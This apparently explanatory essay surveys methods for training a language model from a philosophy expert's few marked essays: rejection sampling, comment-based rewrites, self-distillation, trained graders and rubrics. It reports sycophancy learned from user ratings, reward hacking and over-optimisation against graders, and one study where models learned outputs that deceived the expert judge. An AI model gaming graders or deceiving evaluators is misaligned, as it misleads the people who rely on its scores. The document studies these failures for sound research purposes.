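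OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so we can't tell from it whether they alone made the model sycophantic. But it shows why testing may miss such a problem. Before a release, the company tried new models on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up rates, among other measures. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in that test.

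Cursor's signal is closer to what the company wants, because a programmer who accepts a suggestion usually intends to use it. A reader may give an essay a thumbs-up only because they enjoyed it or already agreed with it. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias. If readers give essays they agree with an extra 5 points on average, 10,000 ratings will measure that preference more precisely than 100 would, and training will reinforce it.

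The philosophy expert might be able to get thousands of ratings from students. Before training on them, she could ask students to rate the 60 essays she has already marked and see how closely their average ratings follow her marks. Sixty essays are enough to tell a strong correlation from none, but too few to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.6. She should also look at the essays where they disagree most. If the students' favourites are confident essays that she gave 45, training on their ratings would make the model write more essays like those.

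## Making training examples out of scores and comments

Supervised fine-tuning trains on example essays, so it doesn't need a grader to score new essays during training. The philosophy expert has no examples, but she doesn't have to write them all herself. She could pick out the model's best essays, comment on weak ones so that the model can rewrite them, or describe what she wants and have a model write essays that fit the description.

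### Keeping the best essays

In rejection sampling, developers keep only a model's highest-scoring outputs and fine-tune the model on those. With pass/fail scores, this means imitating the outputs that passed, which is the maximum-likelihood gradient from the previous section. The expert could keep the top 6 of her 60 essays as training examples with no extra work.

The six essays are probably not as good as their marks, because a lucky marking error helps an essay into the top six. Suppose, as before, that true quality has a standard deviation of 15 points and the marking error one of 5, and that both follow a bell curve. The marks then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 5²), or 15.8. The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so the six marks should be about 28 points above the average mark. True quality accounts for 225/250 of the variance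 in the marks, or nine tenths, and the same share of the lead is real:

true lead = 1.755 × 15.8 × 0.9 ≈ 25 points

The table repeats the calculation for a larger marking error and for a larger selection.

| Essays kept | Marking error | Apparent lead over the average | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 60 | 5 | 28 | 25 |
| 6 of 60 | 15 | 37 | 19 |
| 20 of 60 | 5 | 17 | 16 |
| 20 of 60 | 15 | 23 | 12 |

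Noisier marking raises the selected essays' average score but lowers their average true quality. These figures are approximations for large samples. With only 60 essays, the true lead in the first row is closer to 24 on average, and any one selection can differ from that by several points.

Some of the lead may also come from easy questions, since the expert has only one essay per question. If half of the variance in true quality comes from the questions, only about 12 of the 25 points reflect better writing. The model can't learn the remaining points, because it doesn't choose its questions.

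Even a model that learned to imitate the six essays perfectly would write essays no better than those six. If none of them contains a serious objection, the model can't learn from them to raise one. It could also learn accidental similarities. In the earlier rough calculation, six essays would agree by chance on about 31 of 1,000 incidental features, and the model could learn any of those. Habits that appear in all of the model's essays do less harm, because it already has them.

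Selection also uses only part of the information in the marks. There are about 50 million ways to choose 6 essays out of 60, so the choice carries at most 26 bits, while the marks carry about 100. The rest of the information in the examples comes from the model.

The expert could use her time better by having the model write several essays on each question. Suppose it writes four essays on each of 50 questions and she keeps the best one for each question. Marking the 200 essays would take her a little over four days, compared with ten weeks to write 50 examples herself. If half of the variance again comes from the questions, the chosen essays would be about 10 points better than the model's average on the same questions. Choosing from 16 essays per question would increase the difference to about 17 points, but marking all 800 would take her more than three weeks.

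Developers can raise the limit on quality by repeating the process, which they call expert iteration. The improved model writes new essays, someone selects the best, and the model trains on those. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) automated this. For each prompt, a language model wrote 16 answers, a grader picked the best, and the program updated the model once before moving on to new answers. In 100 training runs with various settings, the grader's scores rose in 85% of runs with this method and 15% of those with reinforcement learning. More than a third of the reinforcement learning runs broke down completely.

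Their loss also penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The penalty helps keep the model's answers varied and makes the model less likely to exploit the grader's mistakes. The grader had learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons, which the expert doesn't have. But she could mark the essays herself for two or three rounds, at four days per round.

### Putting the mark in the prompt

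Rejection sampling throws away most of the essays. Another method keeps all 60 and adds each essay's mark to its prompt, as in "Write an essay that would get 62 out of 100". The supervised loss has no term for a mark, but a prompt can contain any text. After training, the expert asks the model for an essay that would get 90.

By Bayes' rule, a model that learned this perfectly would follow

p(essay | prompt, mark) ∝ p(essay | prompt) × p(mark | prompt, essay)

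The first factor is how often the original model writes the essay, and the second is how likely the essay is to get the requested mark. So if asked for a 90, the model would still write the kinds of essays it wrote before, but more of those likely to get a 90. Asking for 100 might not work if no essay in the training data had received more than 90.

Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, tested this on summaries of online posts. A model with 6 billion weights wrote 96 summaries of each post. A grader scored them, and the researchers sorted them into five groups labelled from "Excellent" to "Horrible". They trained the model on two summaries from each group, then asked it for "Excellent" ones in the next round. After about 19,000 prompts, or roughly 1.8 million scored summaries, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries in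 half of its comparisons with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning on 116,000 prompts. When the researchers replaced the labels with new symbols that had no prior meaning, the share fell to 36%, presumably because the model had some idea of what "excellent" meant before training.

They also found it crucial to rank each summary against others of the same post instead of against all summaries. The expert can't do that with only one essay per question. With five grades, she would also have only 12 essays per grade.

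Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses the simpler labels "good" and "bad", and the good and bad outputs can answer different prompts. It makes good outputs more likely than they were under the original model, and bad ones less likely. A single bad essay can dominate training if the program keeps pushing its probability down. KTO prevents this because its loss levels off as an output's probability moves far from where it started.

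To use KTO, the expert would have to turn her marks into labels, and many labels would be wrong. With a pass mark of 60 and a marking error of 5, an essay that deserves 62 would fail about one time in three. She could avoid most of these mistakes by labelling the top 20 essays good and the bottom 20 bad, and leaving out the rest. But she would then have only 40 labels, and developers normally train on many thousands.

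### Rewriting essays from comments

Selection and labels only change how often the model writes things it can already write. With a comment, the expert can ask for something that none of the 60 essays contains. For example, the expert might write, "You never explain why a promise to someone who has died should bind anybody. Raise that objection before your conclusion, and answer it."

At 1.5 bits per token, a 50-token comment carries about 75 bits, compared with 1.7 for a mark. Sixty such comments would carry about 4,500 bits, as much as two example essays. But nearly all of a comment is about what the expert wants, while much of an example essay is incidental wording. A comment is also about the model's own writing, so it covers faults that never occur in an expert's essays, such as a muddled third paragraph.

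Researchers first used comments to produce new examples. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote comments on 100 summaries by a version of GPT-3. The model used each comment to write 20 new versions of the summary, and a program chose the one closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen versions, without the comments. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the original summaries instead. With 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

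The method works only if the model can act on a comment. In a test that asked models to delete particular words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the version with 6.7 billion succeeded 8.7% of the time. Current models revise text far more reliably, so this requirement is less of an obstacle than it was in 2022.

In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) applied the method to short Python programs. They took tasks that a model with 6.1 billion weights had failed in all 30 attempts and had people explain what was wrong with one of the failed programs and how to fix it. A second copy of the model, trained on 44 human repairs, then tried to repair the programs for 128 other tasks. It succeeded on 78, and those repairs became the training examples. The table shows how often the original model's programs passed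 every test after training on different solutions.

| Training examples | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The dataset's own reference solutions | 22% |
| Human repairs | 33% |
| The model's repairs, from human comments | 36% |
| GPT-3.5's repairs, from its own comments | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |

Training on the reference solutions didn't help, even though they were correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that these solutions were too different from what the model would write, whereas the repairs kept most of the model's program and changed the faulty part. If the same is true of essays, the expert may get better results by having the model's essays repaired than by replacing them with her own.

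The comments were expensive. Annotators took 27 minutes per program on average and received $23, though this included repairing the program themselves for the researchers' comparison. Chen and colleagues also had unit tests to discard failed repairs. Essays have no similar test, so the expert would have to read the rewrites.

The method did less well on summaries when the comments came from hired annotators. With 5,000 comments, judges preferred the model's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after training on human summaries and 27.3% after training on first drafts. All these figures are lower than in the 2022 study because the human summaries were much better this time. With 100 comments, the rewrites worked no better as training examples than the first drafts. Chen and colleagues think the comments may explain much of the difference from the earlier result. The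 researchers wrote the 2022 comments themselves and often stated what the summary should include, while the annotators' comments varied more. The expert should therefore write "Explain why the promise outlives the friend" rather than "The argument is thin".

Choosing the best rewrite automatically also proved difficult. When a program chose the rewrite closest in meaning to the comment, judges liked it no better than one picked at random. They preferred a language model's choice to a random one 56% of the time, and the longest rewrite did best, at 65%. These summaries had at most 48 tokens, so a longer one could include more of the post, but extra length in a 1,500-token essay is more likely to be padding.

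Chen and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the method works on longer outputs. They also found that the model repaired fewer programs when a comment covered more bugs, so if the expert has five complaints about an essay, she could have the model address them one at a time.

If she spends ten minutes on each comment and ten reading each rewrite, she could go through all 60 essays in two and a half days. She should mark the rewrites too, mixed in with the originals so that she doesn't favour them. A rise of 10 points on one essay could be marking error, since the difference between two marks has an error of about 7. The average difference over 60 essays has an error of only about 1 point, so she would know before any training whether the rewrites are better. A likely failure is that the model adds a paragraph beginning "One might object" and leaves the argument as it was.

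The comments provide what was missing, but the model must be able to act on them. If it can't, a stronger model could write the new versions, and the examples would then also reflect some of that model's ability and habits.

### Putting the comment in the prompt

The expert could also put her comments in the prompts, as with marks. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* trains a model to reproduce each answer from the question and the comment the answer received. After training, the user gives the model a question and a comment full of praise, and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn that comment.

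In the experiments, GPT-5-nano commented on answers to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, averaged 27.0% on five tests before training and 28.8% after training on a fixed set of commented answers. Rejection sampling reached 30.4%. When the model instead kept writing new answers and receiving new comments, the comment method reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for reinforcement learning with scores from the same grader. This took about 30 rounds of 8,192 commented answers each, or roughly a quarter of a million comments.

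The model learned what the comments meant. On one test, it got 68.5% of the problems right when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. But when it was praised for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for concision, and shortened them again until training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length. An expert who often writes "nicely concise" could cause the same cycle if she repeats the training over several rounds.

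Free comments don't always work in this role. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced their five grades with free comments from GPT-3.5, the trained model's summaries were no better than before. Comments may have worked better in the mathematics experiments because they were short and followed a fixed style, or because the model was newer.

### Comments seen only in training

A model usually improves an answer after reading a comment on it, but there is no comment when the model is in use. Several methods from 2026 train the model to write as if it had already seen one. In self-distillation, the same model is used as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has the comment in its prompt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

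Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, don't have the teacher write anything new. It rereads the student's attempt, and each token gets its own advantage:

advantage = log p(token | prompt, comment, earlier tokens) − log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose an essay opens "Promises matter in every society", and the expert comments, "Start from what is odd about this case." Without the comment, the model gives "matter" a probability of 0.30 after "Promises". With the comment, the probability might fall to 0.05, so the advantage is log(0.05/0.30), or −1.8. A later sentence unrelated to the comment keeps about the same probability, so its advantage is close to zero. In reinforcement learning with one mark per essay, all 1,500 tokens would have the same advantage.

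This method reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming problems, with error messages as comments, compared with 41.2% for reinforcement learning on scores. It matched the final accuracy of reinforcement learning with a quarter of the attempts. The advantage was greater for larger models, which fits the idea that the teacher has to understand the comment.

Hübotter and colleagues also tried the method with scores alone. When one attempt at a question succeeded, they showed it to the teacher in place of a comment while the teacher reread the failed attempts. Average accuracy on science questions and tool use was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for reinforcement learning. If the expert had four essays on each question, she could similarly use the best one as a comment on the other three.

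A comment on specific passages seems to teach more than a complete reference solution does. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that critiques tied to the steps of an attempt gave results 5.27 percentage points better than a reference solution did. A reference solution is worded differently from the attempt and may take another approach, so a teacher that has seen it lowers the probability of correct steps as well as faulty ones. A critique mostly affects the steps where the reasoning fails.

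### Results on writing and other subjective tasks

The evidence closest to the essays comes from story writing. Song and colleagues had a model with 8 billion weights write a story, read a comment on it and write a second version. They then trained the model to write the second version from the original prompt alone. On LitBench, a test of story writing, the model's average score out of 10 rose from 4.20 to 8.80, compared with 6.83 after reinforcement learning on scores. On WritingBench, which includes other kinds of writing, the score rose less, from 5.71 to 6.71, compared with 5.92 after reinforcement learning on scores.

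Each rewrite's weight in training, called its advantage, was its score minus the average score of the first versions. If four first versions average 60 and all four rewrites get 80, each rewrite has an advantage of 20. Ordinary GRPO would subtract the average score of the rewrites instead. Each advantage would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the rewrites, even though the comments had raised the average score by 20 points.

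The comments came from a model with about 30 times as many weights, so the small model was learning partly from a stronger one. The method did not perform well on puzzles and mathematics when Song and colleagues replaced the comments with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Models also scored the stories, and an expert might not have liked the same ones.

Comments don't help with every subjective task. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate people in ten kinds of task, such as playing a character from a novel or making the mistakes a pupil would make in mathematics. The model's average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 after reinforcement learning on scores alone and 0.726 with comments from a model. But on the character and mathematics tasks, it scored slightly lower with comments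 than without them.

People often comment on a model's answers without being asked. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained models on about 50,000 exchanges, taken from 14,000 conversations, in which a user replied to an answer, for example to complain that it ignored an instruction. The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B's score on a creative writing test rose from 13.7 to 16.2, while the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The answers in those conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the expert's comments could be useful even for training a model other than the one that wrote her essays.

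If the teacher is a different, stronger model, the student may also learn teacher preferences that have nothing to do with the comment. For example, when the comment is about the opening, the student might also pick up the teacher's preference for short paragraphs. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) deals with this by comparing the teacher's predictions before and after it sees the comment, and training the student only on the difference.

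None of these experiments used as few as 60 comments from one person. Rewriting seems safer for the expert, because she can read every example before the model trains on it. Self-distillation uses the comments to adjust the model's probabilities directly, so she would see their effect only in the essays the finished model writes.

### Essays written to a description

An expert's comments on many essays often repeat the same few requests. If the expert can write these down once as principles, a model can produce examples without a comment on each essay. In context distillation, a model answers prompts that include a written principle, and developers then fine-tune it to give the same answers without the principle. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, extended this idea. A model drafted an answer, criticised it against a human-written principle, and revised it. Developers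 then fine-tuned the model on the revisions.

These methods suit principles that apply everywhere. Most requests apply only in some situations, and a model can easily apply them too widely. For example, a model trained on the expert's request "Raise the most serious objection to your own view" might start objecting to itself in a summary of Kant or a thank-you letter.

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a method to prevent this that starts from a single sentence of feedback. GPT-4 writes some prompts to which the feedback applies, and others that look similar but to which it doesn't. For the expert, "Is it wrong to break this promise?" would be the first kind and "What did Hume say about promises?" the second. The researchers also add unrelated prompts from an existing dataset.

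For each prompt where the feedback applies, the model writes an ordinary answer and then revises it to follow the feedback. Training makes the revision more likely relative to the ordinary answer. For other prompts, the model trains on its own original answers so that its behaviour stays the same. The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a model with the feedback in its prompt, and applied it 30% less where it didn't belong.

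The expert should give the reason for each request. A model can satisfy "Raise an objection" with a weak one. If she adds that readers who disagree should find their own best argument in the essay, the model can choose among objections and work out that a summary of Kant doesn't need one. I expect this to improve the examples, but she can check by having the model write ten essays from the description with reasons and ten from the one without, then marking all 20 without knowing which is which.

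A description adds only what the expert puts into words, and the model has to fill in the rest from what it already knows. If the model is bad at judging what makes an objection serious, it will write hundreds of essays with poor objections, and fine-tuning on those essays will train it to keep writing them. The expert should score a sample of the essays before training. If essays written using the description are no better than the original 60, training on them won't help.

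If a stronger model does better with the same description, it can write the examples instead. Suppose its essays average 80 and her own model's average 60. She could have it write four essays on each of 50 questions and keep the best of each four, as before, with the same four days of marking. The examples would then average more than 80, compared with about 70 if her own model wrote the essays. They would also contain phrases and arguments the stronger model often uses, and with only 50 essays her model would probably learn some of those too.

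## Training a grader on few expert scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new essay the model writes, and the philosophy expert can't mark thousands of essays. A trained grader could mark them for her. Supervised training can use her 60 records as they are to train this grader, even though they contain no examples of good writing, because each record pairs an essay with a mark for the grader to imitate.

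The difficulty comes once reinforcement learning starts. The model's essays change, so the grader has to mark essays unlike those it learned from. The model also learns to exploit the grader's errors.

### From marks to a grader

Developers usually build a grader from a pretrained language model, whose training text included many essays and opinions about essays. One method replaces the network's last layer, which computes a logit for each token, with a layer that computes a single number. Training then adjusts the weights to bring this number close to the expert's mark.

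Another method trains the grader on preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which avoids the problem of keeping marks on a consistent scale. The grader still gives each answer a number, r, and training assumes that

p(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. If the person picks B, training raises r(B) and lowers r(A).

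The expert could turn her marks into preferences by pairing up the essays. Sixty essays make 1,770 pairs, but the pairs contain no more information than the 60 marks. Every pair also compares essays on different questions, so the grader would partly learn which questions are easy. That knowledge is useless in GRPO, which compares essays on the same question.

A grader can also be an ordinary language model with marking instructions in its prompt. This kind of grader needs no training. It reads the essay, writes an assessment and then gives a mark.

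### How many labels graders have needed

In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts. OpenAI trained a grader on their choices, then trained GPT-2 to score well with the grader. Five thousand choices were enough to teach GPT-2 to continue a passage in a cheerful or descriptive style, but summarising articles took 60,000. A choice among four carries at most 2 bits of information, so 60,000 choices carry up to 120,000 bits, compared with about 100 in the expert's marks.

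Even 60,000 choices did not produce the summaries the researchers wanted. They had asked the labellers to penalise inaccuracy, and sentences copied from the article are the quickest to check. The labellers favoured copied sentences, so the model learned to copy. After training, only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, down from 91.7%. The researchers judged 29 of 30 summaries accurate, up from 6 of 30, but unlike the labellers, they still thought the human-written summaries were better. A grader trained on the philosophy expert's marks would also learn her habits, as well as her standards.

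For summaries, OpenAI also had to collect new choices throughout training, because a grader trained only on the original GPT-2's texts worked poorly. All 60 of the expert's essays come from the original model, so her grader would have the same weakness.

Newer methods learn more from each label. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, needed fewer than 20,000 preferences to match a result that took 200,000 with a standard method, which collects every preference before training starts. Their method updates the grader and the model after every 64 preferences, and selects the answers on which a preference would be most informative.

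To find those answers, they gave the grader 100 extra output networks, each with different random starting weights. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the program picked the two on which the 100 predictions varied most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Choosing between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have taught the grader almost nothing, so the program picked "positive" and "Neutral."

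Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would be as effective as a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. The preferences also came from a large model instead of people. Even 20,000 labels is more than 300 times as many as the philosophy expert has, and hers would not fill a single batch of 64.

Selecting examples carefully may not help at all with so few labels. Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing the examples from which to write a grader's instructions: picking them at random, picking those on which the grader's own repeated scores varied most, and picking those on which it disagreed most with the expert. The resulting graders were equally good on average. There was more variation between sets of instructions written from the same examples, so the expert would do better to try several versions of the instructions than to deliberate over which essays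 to include.

### A judge of philosophical arguments

The dataset most similar to the expert's marks is a collection of 951 critiques of philosophical positions, nearly all rated by the same person (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025, *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*).

One of the positions is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique finds the "ought" in the second premise, because calling all of her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. It received between 0.95 and 1. The two critiques begin with the same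 sentence and sound equally confident, and the language model Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9.

Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, the main rater's 946 ratings would have taken about 20 working days. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

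Experts sometimes disagree on these ratings. Four of them gave 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 to a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make people less free. Most large disagreements arose because experts read the position or the critique differently, and discussion usually resolved them. For one set of 52 critiques, the discussions took seven to eight hours of meetings. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the makers estimate that even an ideal grader's ratings would correlate with the experts' average ratings at only about 0.85.

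*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B on these ratings. Few of the ratings come with comments, and writing out the reasoning behind each one would have taken far longer than giving the rating. The judge therefore immediately outputs a single digit from 0 to 9, and its score is the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities.

The training target is a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. A mark of 62 out of 100 becomes 5.6 on a scale of 0 to 9. With a standard deviation of one digit, the target probabilities are 37% for 6, 34% for 5, 15% for 7 and 11% for 4. A judge that outputs 5 is therefore penalised only slightly, which is reasonable because the expert might have given a slightly different mark on another day. If the judge were trained only to match the rating on average, it could split its probability between distant digits such as 2 and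 9.

The researchers tested the judge by having it compare critiques of the same position. When it puts two critiques in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between the expert's ratings: 0.02 for critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43, but 0.7 for critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2. The error is the average penalty. Training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, over five splits of the data into training and test sets. The table shows one of the splits.

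| Training | Critiques used | Error on new critiques |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.1106 |
| 3 epochs | 343 | 0.0758 |
| 12 epochs | 262 | 0.0532 |

Longer training thus halved the original error, even with fewer critiques.

Much of the improvement came from spotting bad critiques written by language models. In one test set, the original model scored 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower at 0.9 or higher. The trained judge scored none of them that high. It may have learned partly to give lower scores to text that reads as model-written, although it kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques. That would not help the philosophy expert, because a model wrote all 60 of her essays and her grader would have to tell the good ones from the bad.

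Still, 262 ratings is only about four times what she has, so this is the most encouraging result for her. She can test how well a grader learns from 60 marks by training one on 45 essays, comparing its marks with hers on the other 15, and repeating this with different essays held out. She should also compare the trained grader with an untrained model given only marking instructions, since training on so few essays could make a grader worse.

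The researchers have not yet trained a model against the judge in these experiments. They expect a major challenge to be reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

### Over-optimisation

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into three parts:

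score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the grader consistently rewards apart from quality, such as length or a confident tone. Noise tends to cancel out over many attempts, but bias doesn't, so a model can raise its score by writing better or by exploiting the bias. Over-optimisation occurs when the grader's scores keep rising while the expert's fall.

A grader that stays the same can help early in training and do harm later. To illustrate, we can add a grader's marks to the four marked essays from before.

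| Essay | Expert's mark | Grader's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 40 | 50 |
| Plain | 55 | 60 |
| Polished but empty | 60 | 70 |
| Original | 85 | 60 |

Ye and Benton derive a rule for what happens next. For a small update, the change in the expert's average mark is roughly proportional to the average of

grader's advantage × expert's advantage

Both averages are 60 here, so the grader's advantages are −10, 0, +10 and 0, and the expert's are −20, −5, 0 and +25. The average product is +50, so training raises the expert's marks, entirely because the model writes fewer muddled essays. Once it stops writing them, three kinds of essay are left, and the advantages must be recalculated from the new averages. The average product is then −22, so further training lowers the expert's marks as the model moves towards the polished but empty essay and away from the original one.

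In practice, the rule is too optimistic. In Ye and Benton's runs, it usually predicted gains even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that some failures, such as incoherent or far too long outputs, appear very suddenly.

Collecting more scores delays over-optimisation but may not prevent it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of an expert. They trained graders with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on about 164,000 of its scores, then trained other models to maximise those graders' scores. Most of these models eventually received the highest possible score from their grader, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. All the graders failed, though the larger ones took longer to do so.

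Before models were trained against them, the largest of the graders had an agreement of 0.88 with the stand-in expert on answers from other models, where 1 is perfect. High agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to train against. When graders also learned the stand-in expert's reasoning, the models trained against them scored highly with the stand-in expert, but those models had learned to write outputs that deceived it.

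### Updating the grader during training

If a grader becomes unreliable as the model changes, one remedy is to keep teaching it. Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks. The first was the story writing described earlier, with a stronger model as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The experts gave written feedback and a score out of 100. In both tasks the grader was a copy of the writing model, so it was much weaker than the expert.

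Training directly on the expert's scores gained 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The researchers measured every other method by the share of this gain it achieved, so 35% for stories is about 14 points.

With prompted graders, they used a loop:

1. Collect the expert's feedback on new outputs, and write marking instructions for the grader from it.
2. Train the model against the grader for 50 steps.
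3. Have the expert score 100 new outputs. If the average has not clearly fallen, go back to step 2. If it has, go back to step 1.

The researchers checked often for over-optimisation because an over-optimised model was hard to repair. Fine-tuned graders stayed reliable for longer, so the researchers updated them every few hundred steps.

| Method | Stories | Research plans | Outputs the expert graded |
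|---|---|---|---|
| Grader with basic instructions | 8% | 39% | Only those used for checks |
| Better prompts for the writer, no training | 0% | 25% | Hundreds to thousands |
| Grader with a rubric | Up to 35% | About 35% | About 3,000 for stories |
| Fine-tuned grader, small batches | About 80% | 100% | 3,000, then 1,500 per update |
| Fine-tuned grader, large batches | 100% | 100% | Stories: 20,000, then 10,000 per update. Plans: 6,000, then 3,000 |

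The prompted graders needed 30 to 50 times fewer graded outputs than training directly on the expert's scores, and the fine-tuned graders needed 3 to 20 times fewer. But for research plans, a rubric did no better than the basic instructions, probably because Haiku 4.5 was already decent at grading them and had less to gain from being told how.

A strong model wrote each rubric after reading only ten outputs, along with the expert's and the grader's assessments of each, and aimed to bring the two sets of assessments closer. Most of the 3,000 graded outputs were used to choose the best rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Later rubrics added little to the gain from the first. Putting five complete examples of the expert's grading in the grader's prompt mostly didn't help, because the model being trained exploited that grader sooner. It did help when each story topic had its own examples,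 which also recovered about 35% of the gap but used about 5,000 graded outputs.

The fine-tuned graders learned to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, including the reasons. Ye and Benton also trained a story grader on the scores alone, using as many outputs as in the large batches, but over-optimisation set in within 200 steps after every update. Graders trained only on the written feedback did as well as those trained on both feedback and scores.

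This is bad news for someone with 60 marks and no comments. The philosophical judge succeeded after learning from bare ratings, but it only had to rate a fixed set of critiques. The scores-only story grader also agreed well with the expert right after each update, and failed only after the model had trained against it for a while.

Two further results count against using the 60 essays alone. Fine-tuning the story grader on a few assessments made it agree with the expert less, and it needed thousands to become clearly better. The researchers also restarted the story model's training from scratch with graders from different stages. Graders trained on outputs from partly trained models recovered the whole gap, while the one trained only on the original model's stories did not.

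Even the smallest sets of scores that have worked contain far more than 60. Marking 3,000 essays at ten minutes each would take the expert 500 hours, enough time to write about 60 example essays. The fine-tuned story grader that needed the fewest assessments used roughly 7,500 in all, an estimate based on the 20-fold saving. If each mark with comments takes 20 minutes, 7,500 would take more than a year of full-time work.

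These numbers might differ with a human expert, whose standards could be less regular than a model's and harder for a grader to learn. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between runs that differed only in random seed.

### Checking with fresh marks

The dependable way to detect over-optimisation is for the expert to mark new essays during training, because the grader's own scores keep rising regardless. At ten minutes per essay, marking 100 essays takes her two working days, so ten such checks in a run of 500 steps would take a month. A check of 25 essays takes about four hours but, as calculated earlier, can only detect falls of about 6 points or more.

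She can make the small checks more useful by using the same 25 questions each time and saving a copy of the model at every check, so she can return to the best one. To see whether her marking has become stricter or more generous, she could mix in a few unlabelled essays from the original model. She can also use the marks from each check in the next update of the grader.

Measuring how well the grader agrees with the expert takes more graded outputs than measuring whether the essays are improving. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 graded outputs to estimate the correlation precisely, and even a positive correlation did not guarantee that training would help.

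Someone also has to read the essays during training. In the GPT-2 project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. By the time they noticed, training had finished, and the model was writing only sexually explicit text, which OpenAI had told its labellers to rate very low.

### Putting standards into a rubric

A rubric lists the expert's criteria with their weights, so the grader doesn't have to infer them from her marks. The grader decides whether an essay meets each criterion. Here is a short rubric for the essays.

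| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Raises the most serious objection to its own argument | 4 |
| Answers that objection | 3 |
| Starts from what is odd about the case | 2 |
| Contains a paragraph that adds nothing | −1 |

An essay's score is the total weight of the good features it has and the bad features it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the features. Negative weights are counted as positive in both totals. For example, an essay with a good opening, an unanswered objection and no padding scores (4 + 2 + 1)/10, or 0.7.

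Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with rubrics like this, and compared the grader's decisions with those of three stronger models. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the grader's scores rose sharply, but the stronger models' scores rose much less. On medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

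The graders tended to give credit by mistake when an answer met only half of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or was on the right topic but said something else. For example, a grader might accept "some may disagree" as an objection. The example rubric has separate lines for raising an objection and answering it because a grader might give credit on a combined line to an answer that did only one.

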